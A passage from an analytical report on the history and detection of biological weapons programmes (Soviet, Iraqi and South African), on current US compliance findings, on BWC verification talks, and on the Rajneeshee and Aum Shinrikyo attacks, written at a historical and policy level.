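The United States and Britain protested privately in the spring of 1990. A presentation from CISSM (2013), a University of Maryland research centre, recounts that Alibek, then still in Moscow, brought the draft official denial to Deputy Foreign Minister Victor Karpov, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter up to fifteen times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

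The public heard very little of this. Washington and London were negotiating with Gorbachev over Germany and nuclear arms, and had reasons to avoid a scandal. The Spectator (1993) said that no British newspaper or magazine had printed Pasechnik's name before its article of January 1993, more than three years after he arrived.

In January 1991 Moscow let American and British specialists visit four Biopreparat sites, and they left more suspicious than before. Alibek joined a return visit to the United States that December, and later said that the abandoned American facilities had convinced him there was no rival programme. He left Russia in 1992 after seventeen years in Biopreparat. In *Biohazard*, Alibek claims to have given American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of its work, which somewhat understates what Pasechnik had already disclosed.

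Later evidence supports the main points of both men's accounts. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had continued until that March. The Politburo papers record debates about it from November 1986, including a proposal to destroy the stockpile and keep everything else. American specialists examined a huge production plant at Stepnogorsk, in newly independent Kazakhstan, and helped dismantle it. Western aid programmes that found civilian work for Biopreparat's scientists also gave foreigners access to many of its institutes.

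The disputes mostly concern matters outside Biopreparat. One is whether the Soviet Union had biological warheads for missiles that could reach the United States, as Alibek and others reported. Leitenberg found no evidence of them and notes that the known delivery systems could not have reached the American mainland outside Alaska. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of the book he wrote with Zilinskas, quotes their finding that no such missile system "was ever completed".

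Alibek also warned that knowledge from the Soviet laboratories had spread to "rogue regimes and terrorist groups". Leitenberg concludes that virtually none of it did. This disagreement matters for assessing non-state threats because former Soviet scientists were for years the most obvious source of expert help. Leitenberg's view fits the record better, since no known terrorist attack has involved such a scientist, though a secret transfer to a government would be much harder to rule out. Alibek later ran biodefence businesses in the United States, so he had a financial interest in the threat he described.

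In September 1992 Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories, but it never opened them. Its negotiators let the talks drag on until they ended in 1996.

### Import records in Iraq

The UN inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991 had powers that no one has had under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place meanwhile. The Council also created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check the biological, chemical and missile work. Iraq ratified the BWC that year at the Council's request.

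Iraq declared only a small defensive research programme, with ten staff at a single site. A report to the United Nations (1997) says that concealment had been government policy since April 1991. For several years the inspectors found suspicious equipment but no weapons.

In autumn 1994, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM began trying to match everything Iraq had bought against what it said it had used. The most telling item was growth medium, the nutrient material laboratories use to grow bacteria. In its April 1995 report to the United Nations (1995), the commission calculated that a state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Iraqi hospitals, the supposed customers, used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

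Iraq called the purchase a mistake. Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage and asked about the other 17. Officials said they had sent it to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed all of it and the paperwork after the war. They said none had gone to regions without riots. Nobody had tried to resupply the hospitals, although plenty of the same material was available. When inspectors challenged the delivery documents Iraq produced, officials admitted that they had "recreated" the documents.

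Iraq also built Al Hakam, an isolated plant that it said was for making animal feed. As a feed plant it would have been one of the largest in the world, yet Iraq could not produce a single public announcement about it. No foreign contractor had visited, and Iraq had given a supplier a false destination for equipment meant for the site. Nasir Hindawi, a former head of the weapons programme, told CNN in 2003 that he had been ordered to call the plant peaceful. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* quotes him as saying that "the inspectors were not fooled".

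The audit could show that Iraq had probably made something it was hiding, but not whether anyone had put it into a weapon. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents for an offensive programme but denied filling any munitions, and it repeated the denial in a formal declaration on 4 August.

Four days later General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, arrived in Jordan and received asylum. Iraq withdrew its declaration on 17 August and said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads before the war. On 20 August an Iraqi general directed the inspectors to a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. They found more than half a million pages of documents in boxes inside a locked chicken house. Most were about nuclear work, but many dealt with the biological, chemical and missile programmes.

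UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes Iraq's July admission to the commission's own investigations, and the dates support this, since the admission came before Kamel defected. Many accounts nevertheless credit his defection with exposing the programme. Taylor, in *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, writes that four years of inspections had "revealed little of substance" before it. The defection did lead Iraq to admit that it had made finished weapons, but not through Kamel's testimony. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), UNSCOM's chairman met him only on the way home from Baghdad, after the new disclosures. The government seems to have confessed because it expected Kamel to talk, and it blamed him for the concealment.

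Iraq said its biological weapons programme began with a policy decision in 1974. The first institute achieved little and closed in 1978. Work resumed in 1985 with about ten people, grew steadily, and became a crash effort after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The army deployed the finished weapons at four sites in January 1991 but never used them. Inspectors warned that this entire account relied on Iraq's own statements.

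Iraq said it had destroyed the weapons itself in mid-1991, on a spoken order whose date nobody could remember. The Iraq Inquiry records that Kamel told UN officials much the same. Iraqi officials showed inspectors a place where they had supposedly destroyed the warheads, then changed their story. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996, but it could never confirm how much agent Iraq had made or destroyed, and its report to the United Nations (1999) said there was "no firm basis" for either figure. These gaps contributed to the mistaken American and British belief in 2002 that Iraq still had such weapons.

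Inspecting Iraq alone was expensive. By the end of 1995 UNSCOM had spent about $100 million on all its work, not counting the aircraft, staff and equipment that governments lent it. Its biological teams were monitoring 79 sites, including universities, vaccine plants, breweries and dairies, because any of them might have had equipment that could be used to make biological weapons.

### Project Coast

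South Africa's apartheid government started Project Coast in 1981, during its war in Angola, and justified it as a defence against chemical weapons. Wouter Basson, an army cardiologist, ran it through front companies. One of them, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories near Pretoria, did the biological work with dozens of staff. The project's scientists supplied poisons and bacteria to police and military units that killed opponents of the government. There is no good evidence that the project ever filled bombs or shells with biological agents.

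The project ended as the apartheid system that had funded it was collapsing. President F. W. de Klerk ordered an inquiry into covert military units in 1992, Basson lost his post, and the government closed the project in 1993. American and British diplomats raised it privately with de Klerk in 1994, shortly before the first democratic election, and afterwards with Nelson Mandela. Most South Africans knew nothing about it until January 1997, when police arrested Basson on charges of selling ecstasy and then found trunks full of project documents.

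The documents reached the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Parliament had set up to investigate abuses under apartheid. The commission held hearings on Project Coast in June and July 1998. Government lawyers asked for closed sessions because they feared the evidence would help others make weapons. The commission heard witnesses in public but withheld some of the documents.

One document from 1989 listed items that Roodeplaat had supplied, including poisoned food, drink and cigarettes. Schalk van Rensburg, a senior scientist there, testified that the most frequent request was for a way to kill one person and make the death look natural. Others described research on reducing the fertility of black women, which apparently produced nothing usable. A former member of a covert unit described an attempt to contaminate the water at a refugee camp in Namibia. The attempt is not known to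 have made anyone ill.

The hearings established what the laboratory was for but produced much weaker evidence about who had died, and it is still not known how many people, if any, the project's biological agents killed. Some witnesses wanted immunity from prosecution, and several contradicted one another. Basson appeared only at the very end and revealed little. The best-documented case, the 1989 poisoning of the church leader Frank Chikane, involved a chemical poison. Chikane survived, and Adriaan Vlok, the former police minister, pleaded guilty in 2007 to attempting to murder him. Basson stood trial from 1999 on charges that included murder, fraud and drug dealing, and the judge acquitted him of all of them in 2002.

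A programme like this is hard to capture in any count of biological attacks, because murders mistaken for illness are never recorded as attacks, and poisonings that are discovered may look like the work of a lone criminal.

### How the programmes came to light

| Programme | Secret work began | Foreign governments or inspectors had strong evidence | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Expansion approved in 1971 | 1989 | 1992 |
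| Iraq | 1974, restarted in 1985 | 1994–95 | 1995 |
| South Africa | 1981 | By 1994 | 1998 |

The Soviet programme was hundreds of times larger than the South African one, yet it stayed hidden at least as long. More people might have talked, but the Soviet state could tell most of them very little and stop the rest from travelling. Pasechnik was able to defect because he was on a business trip to France. The programme's size also did less to reveal it to outside observers than one might expect, because much of the equipment was dual use.

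In the Soviet and South African cases, insiders supplied the decisive evidence of what the programmes were for. In Iraq the import records came first, and they were useful because inspectors could demand an explanation, visit the hospitals' suppliers and warehouses, and return when the explanation changed. An analyst abroad with the same invoices would have had strong suspicions but no way to test them, which suggests that hidden programmes are hard to find from trade data alone.

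The Biological Weapons Convention contributed very little to any of these discoveries. After Sverdlovsk, the United States used the treaty's consultation procedure and received a false answer. It could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto action in the Security Council. UNSCOM's authority came from the Council's ceasefire terms rather than the convention. From 1987 the parties exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, but the Soviet ones left out the offensive programme. The ban may even have made the Soviet programme harder to detect. Zilinskas attributes its extreme secrecy to the fact that it was about to become illegal.

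The treaty gave the United States and Britain legal grounds to protest once they had Pasechnik's evidence, and it gave Yeltsin a clear reason to renounce the programme. But in each of these cases, something went wrong for the state. Iraq lost a war, South Africa's government gave up power through negotiations, and the Soviet Union lost a senior scientist and then collapsed. A stable government that kept its scientists at home and its purchases modest could have run a programme in the same years without leaving comparable evidence.

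## What states are suspected of holding today

No government admits to having a biological weapons stockpile. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) that did so would be admitting to a violation, and the few states outside the treaty have not declared any stockpiles either. The treaty has no inspectors, so the public has to rely mostly on the intelligence assessments that governments choose to publish.

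The most detailed public judgements come from the United States, whose president must report to Congress each year on how well other countries keep their arms control commitments. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers events in 2024. The department does not appear to have published a 2026 edition. At least one AI company has cited the report in a risk assessment.

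### The American findings

The department uses "violation" when the United States has determined that a state broke its obligations, and "compliance concern" when the United States has reason to think a state may have done so but the facts or the law remain uncertain.

| Country | Grade | Finding on weapons work | Yearly declarations under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Violation | "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" | Submitted, but omit all military sites |
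| North Korea | Violation | Has a national offensive programme and can produce agents for military use | One empty return, in 1990 |
| Iran | Concern | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Since 2011, only 2016 and 2021, both incomplete |
| China | Concern | Military research on toxins with possible weapons uses; may not have eliminated an old programme | Submitted since 1989, but omit the old programme |

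The department does not accuse any country of holding a stockpile in these findings. It defines a programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to obtain, develop or keep agents for possible use as weapons, so research alone can qualify. The department comes closest to alleging a stockpile in the case of Russia. It believes that Russia can produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes, and that Russia never destroyed or converted everything it inherited from the Soviet programme.

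The public evidence against Russia mostly concerns its secrecy and its facilities. Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme, and its military laboratories remain closed to outsiders. It is also spending heavily on the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute in Sergiyev Posad, once the Soviet army's centre for turning viruses into weapons. The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from George Mason University's biodefence programme, mentions a new maximum-containment laboratory at a Russian military virology site. Such a laboratory would be useful for both weapons work and vaccine research.

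The finding on North Korea is just as firm, but outsiders have even less evidence to test it against. The department cites factories that could support weapons work, scientific cooperation with other countries and North Korea's claims about gene editing. All of this concerns capability, and the department has not published what convinced it that the leadership ordered a programme.

The department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and has seen no evidence that China dismantled it. It also objects to toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. The drafting is careless in places. The summary describes activities that China "previously engaged in", but the analysis dates such research to 2024. One passage says China signed the treaty in 1972, although the People's Republic joined only in 1984.

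The department judges that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. This judgment is about ability, and it would be true of almost any country with trained biologists and an internet connection. The Washington Times (2025) went further, reporting that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort".

Some of these findings have become firmer over time. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* quotes the 2012 edition as calling it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations. By 2021 the department was accusing Russia of maintaining an offensive programme. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), Russia was the only country in the biological section of the 2018 edition, and the 2019 edition added the others. These changes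 may reflect new intelligence, a new administration or a greater willingness to publish. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the supporting detail is in secret annexes.

The department judges compliance with treaties, so it does not assess Israel, which has never signed the BWC. Some specialists suspect Israel of past offensive research, and its government declines to discuss the subject.

### Denials and the Ukraine laboratories

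All four governments deny the charges. In 2021 the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, complained of a "lack of any conclusive evidence" and dismissed that year's US report as "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. China says it has always complied with the treaty and blames the United States for blocking verification. Iran often points out that Iraq attacked its people with chemical weapons in the 1980s. In 2015, after an American analyst suggested that a North Korean pesticide institute could make anthrax, North Korea sarcastically invited the whole US Congress to visit.

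These denials are weak evidence either way. The Soviet denials were false. Iraq lied when it denied having biological weapons in 1991, but its denial in 2002 was true.

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has claimed that American-backed laboratories there were doing military biological research, including work on weaponised mosquitoes. The Kyiv Post (2026) reports that Ukraine, the United States and independent experts reject this claim and describe the work as ordinary disease tracking and laboratory safety.

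The American-funded laboratories in Ukraine do exist. The Deep Dive's *What Gabbard Called Never-Before-Seen Intelligence Was a Decades-Old Pentagon Program* puts American spending at roughly $200 million across 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites, all of which the Ukrainian government owns and runs. The Pentagon published these details in March 2022. The money came from a programme that began by securing weapons materials in former Soviet states. Public health laboratories routinely keep dangerous organisms because they need samples to diagnose disease, so a list of pathogens alone is not evidence of a weapon.

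Russia took its complaint to the United Nations in March 2022. DisinfoWatch's *Tulsi Gabbard biolab report feeds Russian state anti-Ukraine media narratives* notes that the UN replied that it was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. UN officials also said they had no mandate or technical means to investigate, so the reply did not establish that no programme existed. Russia then called a consultative meeting of the BWC's parties, which ended without agreement. In October it became the first state to file a formal complaint with the Security Council under the treaty. On 2 November the Council voted on Russia's proposal for an investigation. Only China joined Russia in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

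In June 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine, in a press release titled *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director, accused earlier officials of hiding the laboratories and said that some had done dangerous research, but did not allege that any had made weapons. A week later, a Russian general argued that the documents supported Moscow's charge that Ukraine had violated the treaty, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026).

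The documents offer little support for either government. The Pandora Report found only four slides, including a draft memo with unresolved comments and two slides taken from a Russian briefing. None came from a finished intelligence assessment. The newsletter is openly hostile to Gabbard, but anyone can check its description against the slides. The director of national intelligence must also approve the State Department's compliance report, so the office's name on a document does not show how reliable its claims are. Although the most famous mistake in this field was a joint assessment, a claim that American agencies have jointly assessed still deserves more weight than a press release from that office.

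### The 2002 misjudgement of Iraq

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment. They wrote it in about three weeks and judged that Iraq had biological weapons, that every main part of its programme was active, and that most parts were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war.

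The claim of an expanded programme depended largely on Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence he had helped build biological weapons plants on trucks, which could move to avoid inspectors. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated nearly a hundred reports based on it. The Germans did not let American officers question him before the war, and doubts among some CIA officers did not affect the estimate.

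In 2005 a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the failure. Analysts had believed that other informants confirmed the story of the trucks. The Defense Intelligence Agency had identified one of these informants as a fabricator in May 2002, but his claims still went into the estimate. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the Security Council, citing eyewitness testimony.

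The analysts had reasons to believe Curveball. Iraq had hidden a real programme for four years after the Gulf War, and UN inspectors had never accounted for all the material. His story fitted that history, and after the inspectors left in 1998 there was little new information to contradict it. Mobile plants would also explain why nobody could find fixed ones, so analysts who accepted that explanation stopped treating the lack of evidence as evidence that Iraq had no programme.

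After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, could search sites, read captured files and question Iraqi scientists in custody. In 2004 it reported that it had found no biological weapons stockpile and no direct evidence of weapons work after 1996. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its weapons and bulk agent in 1991 and 1992, much as Iraqi officials had said, although the group could not document all the destruction. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had announced in May 2003 that two captured trailers were mobile weapons plants, but the Survey Group concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

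### Errors in both directions

American and British agencies had made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union. They did not grasp the scale of the Soviet programme until Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Analysts had taken missing evidence as a reason to think the Soviet threat was modest, whereas in Iraq they took it as a sign of skilful concealment.

A single source was decisive in both cases. A rule against trusting lone defectors would have prevented the error about Iraq, but it would also have prolonged the one about the Soviet Union. The two accounts differed in how well they held up when checked. Visits to Biopreparat sites strengthened Pasechnik's account. UN inspectors who went to Curveball's supposed workplace in February 2003 found nothing to support his, and the invasion went ahead the next month.

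In May 2002 John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said that Cuba had at least a limited offensive biological weapons research effort. American agencies reviewed the question in 2004 and agreed that it was unclear whether Cuba had such an effort or had ever had one.

These cases are too few and too different to yield an error rate for intelligence on biological weapons, but they give some guidance on the 2025 findings. The case against Russia is the strongest, because Russia inherited a proven programme and has never shown that it dismantled it. Even so, the evidence that dismantlement was incomplete is much better than the evidence for any particular weapon today. The North Korean finding requires the most trust in secret sources. The department's findings on Iran and China are more cautious than the 2002 estimate, and the department openly states what it does not know.

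News from closed laboratories rarely shows whether a state has a biological weapons program. When an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in the autumn of 2026, officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Plague occurs naturally in parts of Russia, and the country has studied it for over a century, so even a badly explained death at such an institute could be an accident in legitimate research.

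### The two smallpox collections

The United States and Russia openly keep smallpox virus, which the Soviet Union once prepared as a weapon. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, other countries destroyed their samples or handed them over. The only two laboratories now permitted to hold the live virus are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and Vector, a Russian state research centre in Siberia.

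These collections are research samples rather than weapons stockpiles, with no munitions and no production for military use. A WHO committee reviews proposed research on the live virus, and WHO teams inspect the safety of both laboratories every two years. The BWC allows work for protective purposes, which include testing vaccines and drugs.

WHO's inspectors check how safely Vector, once part of Biopreparat, handles its declared smallpox samples, but they do not search Russia for undeclared ones. Western suspicion has centred on the military institute in Sergiyev Posad, which worked on smallpox in Soviet times and which no WHO team inspects.

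WHO's member states agreed in 1996 that the last samples should be destroyed by June 1999. They postponed the date, then in 2002 allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for further research without setting a new date. The United States and Russia asked for another five years in 2011. Iran led the opposition, and the member states agreed only to discuss it again in 2014, when they again failed to set a date.

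Supporters of destroying the remaining smallpox samples argue that few people are now immune, and that an accident or theft could bring back a disease that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. They also say that scientists have already used the samples to develop new vaccines and drugs. An explosion at the Vector laboratory in 2019 added to their concern, although Russian officials said it happened away from any dangerous material.

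Supporters of retention reply that researchers still need live smallpox virus to test treatments, and that destroying the known samples would do nothing about hidden or forgotten ones. In 2014 workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found six vials from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. A WHO advisory group concluded in 2015 that, because of advances in synthetic biology, nobody could ever again rule out the return of smallpox. That conclusion weakens both the case for destruction as a permanent solution and the claim that the world's safety depends on the known samples.

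### From stored agent to latent capability

The smallpox dispute is about material stored at known sites. A state that wants biological weapons may now find stored agent the least attractive part of a programme, because agents deteriorate and a filled bomb is hard to explain away if an inspector or defector reveals it. A vaccine plant is legal, earns money and could switch to military production when ordered. The Soviet programme relied heavily on such plants.

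After a thorough investigation, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had no biological weapons stockpile or programme in 2003. It also judged that Iraq could have restarted an elementary programme within weeks or months of deciding to do so, which means that even a correct finding that Iraq had no weapons could have been out of date within months.

The U.S. State Department assesses Iran similarly. It believes Iran keeps the flexibility to turn legitimate research into a capability to produce lethal agents if its leaders demand it, but does not know whether those leaders have ordered anyone to maintain this flexibility. Without such an order, Iran's position would resemble that of many countries with a good pharmaceutical industry. The department worries more about Iran than about those countries because of Iran's military-linked research on toxins and its incomplete declarations.

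A state with latent capability is still well short of a usable weapon, because it would also need munitions, tests and trained forces. But if capability is widespread, the threat depends mainly on what leaders intend, which is harder for intelligence agencies to learn than capability and can change faster.

AI matters to states mainly because better tools could shorten the time between an order and a weapon without enlarging a stockpile. Inspectors who counted munitions would not detect this change, so any system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention would have to examine people, research and purposes.

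### Verification talks in 2025 and 2026

A verification system for the BWC looked unlikely after 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol after years of negotiation. In September 2025 President Donald Trump surprised specialists by promising the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* treats the speech as a possible end to more than two decades of American opposition. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant", but that the United States had taken no further action by early December.

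Specialists disagree about how much AI could help with verification, though according to Fluegel none expects it to fill the gap alone. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help governments collect and compare information but cannot create a verification system that governments have not agreed to. For example, software could have flagged Iraq's imports of growth medium, but only inspectors could test the official explanation for them.

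American diplomats in Geneva took a narrower position than the president's speech had suggested. Delegates broadly agreed in February 2026 that the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, should create a working group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States wanted that group to examine only the ban on weapons and the duty to destroy them. Many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some hoped to include the promise of scientific cooperation with poorer countries. In August the Americans also questioned the draft's language on legally binding measures. Supporters of that language argue that no effective verification system has ever been voluntary.

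The draft as a whole advanced quickly. Delegates had agreed on only about 60 per cent of the text, at least informally, when the February session began, and on nearly all of it by the end of August. The hardest part was still unresolved. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) points to export controls, where some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology and others insist on their right to refuse a sale. CBW Events identifies Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. Russia was also still pressing a proposal on military laboratories abroad, which continued its complaint about Ukraine.

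All of this agreement is provisional. If the final session in December does not adopt the whole document, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted earlier. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that the process could implode and undo years of work. Some delegates have begun to ask whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol might be a better basis for new measures. The Protocol bans only use, so it could support investigations after a suspected attack but would give no one the right to look for a hidden programme.

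## Attacks and attempts by groups and individuals

Police and prosecutors uncovered the best-known biological attacks by non-state actors, often late, and in more than one case only because the attackers had committed other crimes. Nearly every assessment of bioterrorism draws on the same three cases: a mass poisoning in Oregon in 1984, a Japanese sect's failed attacks in the early 1990s, and the anthrax letters of 2001. The sect had by far the most money and people, but its biological weapons caused no known human casualties.

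### The Rajneeshees in Oregon

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a ranch in thinly populated Wasco County, Oregon, and began to build a city there. They soon fell out with their neighbours. Dozens of followers moved into the nearby town of Antelope, outvoted its few residents and took over the council. According to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*, after opponents blocked the new city late in 1983, the commune set out to win control of the county government in the November 1984 election.

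The commune's leaders tried to add votes for their candidates by bringing in thousands of homeless people from cities across the United States and registering them. To reduce the opposing vote, Rajneesh's chief assistant Ma Anand Sheela and several others decided to make residents too ill to vote. About a dozen members took part, according to Food Safety News. Ma Anand Puja, a nurse who headed the commune's medical corporation, ran the effort with a lab assistant. The commune was wealthy, but the plot cost little, and none of the plotters is known to have had a background in weapons.

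In September and October 1984, members carried out a trial run by contaminating restaurant food in The Dalles, the county's largest town, with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. Health officials recorded 751 illnesses and no deaths. The true number of illnesses may be higher, because The Dalles is on an interstate highway and travellers could have fallen ill after leaving.

The group never carried out the larger poisoning it had planned for the election. Pacific University's account emphasises that residents rallied against the commune, which realised it could not win and withdrew its candidates. Food Safety News emphasises that officials refused to let the homeless recruits vote. On either account, the plotters stopped because a second poisoning would no longer have helped them. They had only wanted to make people ill, and had done so to hundreds, so the absence of deaths was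 not a failure.

It took a year to establish the cause of the outbreak. State and federal epidemiologists investigated at once and considered sabotage, but concluded that infected restaurant workers had probably spread the bacteria. Nobody had claimed responsibility, and salmonella outbreaks are common. In February 1985 James Weaver, an Oregon congressman, accused the commune in a speech to the House of Representatives. His case was well reasoned but circumstantial, and he said the state's news media gave him "no credence".

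Investigators solved the case after the group's leaders fell out. On 14 September 1985, Sheela and several others suddenly left the commune. The Oregon Encyclopedia links their departure to growing evidence of other crimes, including arson, wiretapping and attempted murder. Rajneesh then publicly accused them of the poisoning, and police searched the commune and found bacteria that matched the outbreak.

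Much of what is known about the planning comes from two insiders who talked to the authorities in 1985: David Knapp, the commune's former mayor, and Ava Kay Avalos, Puja's lab assistant. The University of Oregon's *Apocalypse Here* notes that the best-known history of the plot relies heavily on them. Both had reason to blame their leaders, so their accounts of who said what are open to doubt. The matching bacteria and the 1986 convictions of Sheela and Puja establish the central facts beyond serious dispute.

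### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, wanted to kill on a far larger scale. It grew out of a yoga studio founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s by Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with some two dozen properties and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), puts its following in the tens of thousands and its donations in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Bergen's membership figure probably includes the sect's many Russian followers. Bleek says the sect spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, so its total wealth is a poor measure of the programme's budget.

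The sect became violent gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The following year, members killed the dead man's best friend when he tried to leave, and later murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son. Early in 1990 Asahara and other members ran for parliament, spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. Asahara then decided to bring about the apocalypse he had long predicted, which he said only his followers would survive.

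About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members worked in the production plants, often without knowing what they were making. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had begun a doctorate in virology, but he was not a microbiologist and had little practical experience with bacteria. Another senior member was a physician.

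The group first tried to make botulinum toxin. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study based on interviews with former members, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) estimate that the group produced about 450 tonnes of liquid. The liquid had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned did not become ill. The leaders released it anyway in 1990, near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and a rival sect's headquarters. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice.

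That autumn police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. After the arrests, the sect expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which interrupted the programme for more than a year.

Asahara restarted the biological work in 1992, this time with anthrax. In 1993 members released their product from the roof of the sect's building in a residential part of Tokyo and later from a truck. Some birds and pets reportedly died, though it is unclear why. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Another attempt with botulinum toxin in 1993, against individuals and a subway station, also failed.

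The sect most likely failed because it never had suitable material. Its anthrax was a harmless strain, and it probably never obtained bacteria that could make useful amounts of botulinum toxin. It had limited where it looked because it feared being traced. Testing was poor, and the leaders ignored the results they did get. They were also easily distracted. They looked into plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, sent members to an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines, and bought land in Australia in the hope of mining uranium for a nuclear bomb.

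Aum had been working on chemical weapons at the same time, and these gradually replaced its biological weapons. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* lists three attacks with sarin, a nerve agent. An attempt to kill a rival religious leader in March 1994 injured only the attackers. An attack in the town of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994 killed seven people. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, injuring more than 5,500 people and eventually killing 13. Sarin, a chemical weapon, caused all of these casualties, although many summaries say Aum carried out a successful attack with "chemical and biological weapons".

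The police had missed several chances to stop the sect. After Matsumoto, they spent months investigating the wrong suspect, a local man who had raised the alarm and whose wife was badly injured. By early 1995 they had linked sarin to Aum and were preparing to search its buildings. Asahara ordered the subway attack partly to disrupt the search.

### Two interpretations of Aum's failure

Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy sect with scientists among its members, tried for several years to kill people with biological weapons and failed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be much harder than many people had claimed. Rosenau regarded obtaining a dangerous strain and spreading it as major hurdles, and also argued that paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent sects may be the least suited to a weapons programme because sound scientific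 judgement is difficult in such groups.

These two arguments have different implications for other groups. If Aum failed because the task is hard, other groups would probably fail too, but if it failed because it was a badly run sect, its failure is much weaker evidence about how a calm and competent group would do. Rosenau could still be right about both if the people most willing to kill at random also tend to run dysfunctional organisations, but one case cannot establish that.

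Bleek finds grounds for "both comfort and concern" in this history. Aum would probably have failed even with dangerous bacteria, because it would have struggled to grow them, endangered its own members, and spread the material badly. But much of Aum's trouble came from bungling, which a later group might avoid. Aum also kept trying after each failure, and each crime it got away with made the next one easier. Bleek therefore thinks that a failed attack may be an early sign of a worse one, and that governments should respond firmly to smaller crimes.

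Bleek had evidence that Rosenau lacked, from interviews Danzig's team held in prison with some of the group's leading members, including men on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the sarin, which had killed people, and apparently never questioned the leading members in detail about biological weapons. At least two of those interviewed said the group had known its anthrax was harmless and had planned to alter it. Earlier analysts had treated the choice of a harmless strain as a blunder, a rehearsal or sabotage. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, considers the new account plausible but thinks the group almost certainly lacked the ability to make such an alteration.

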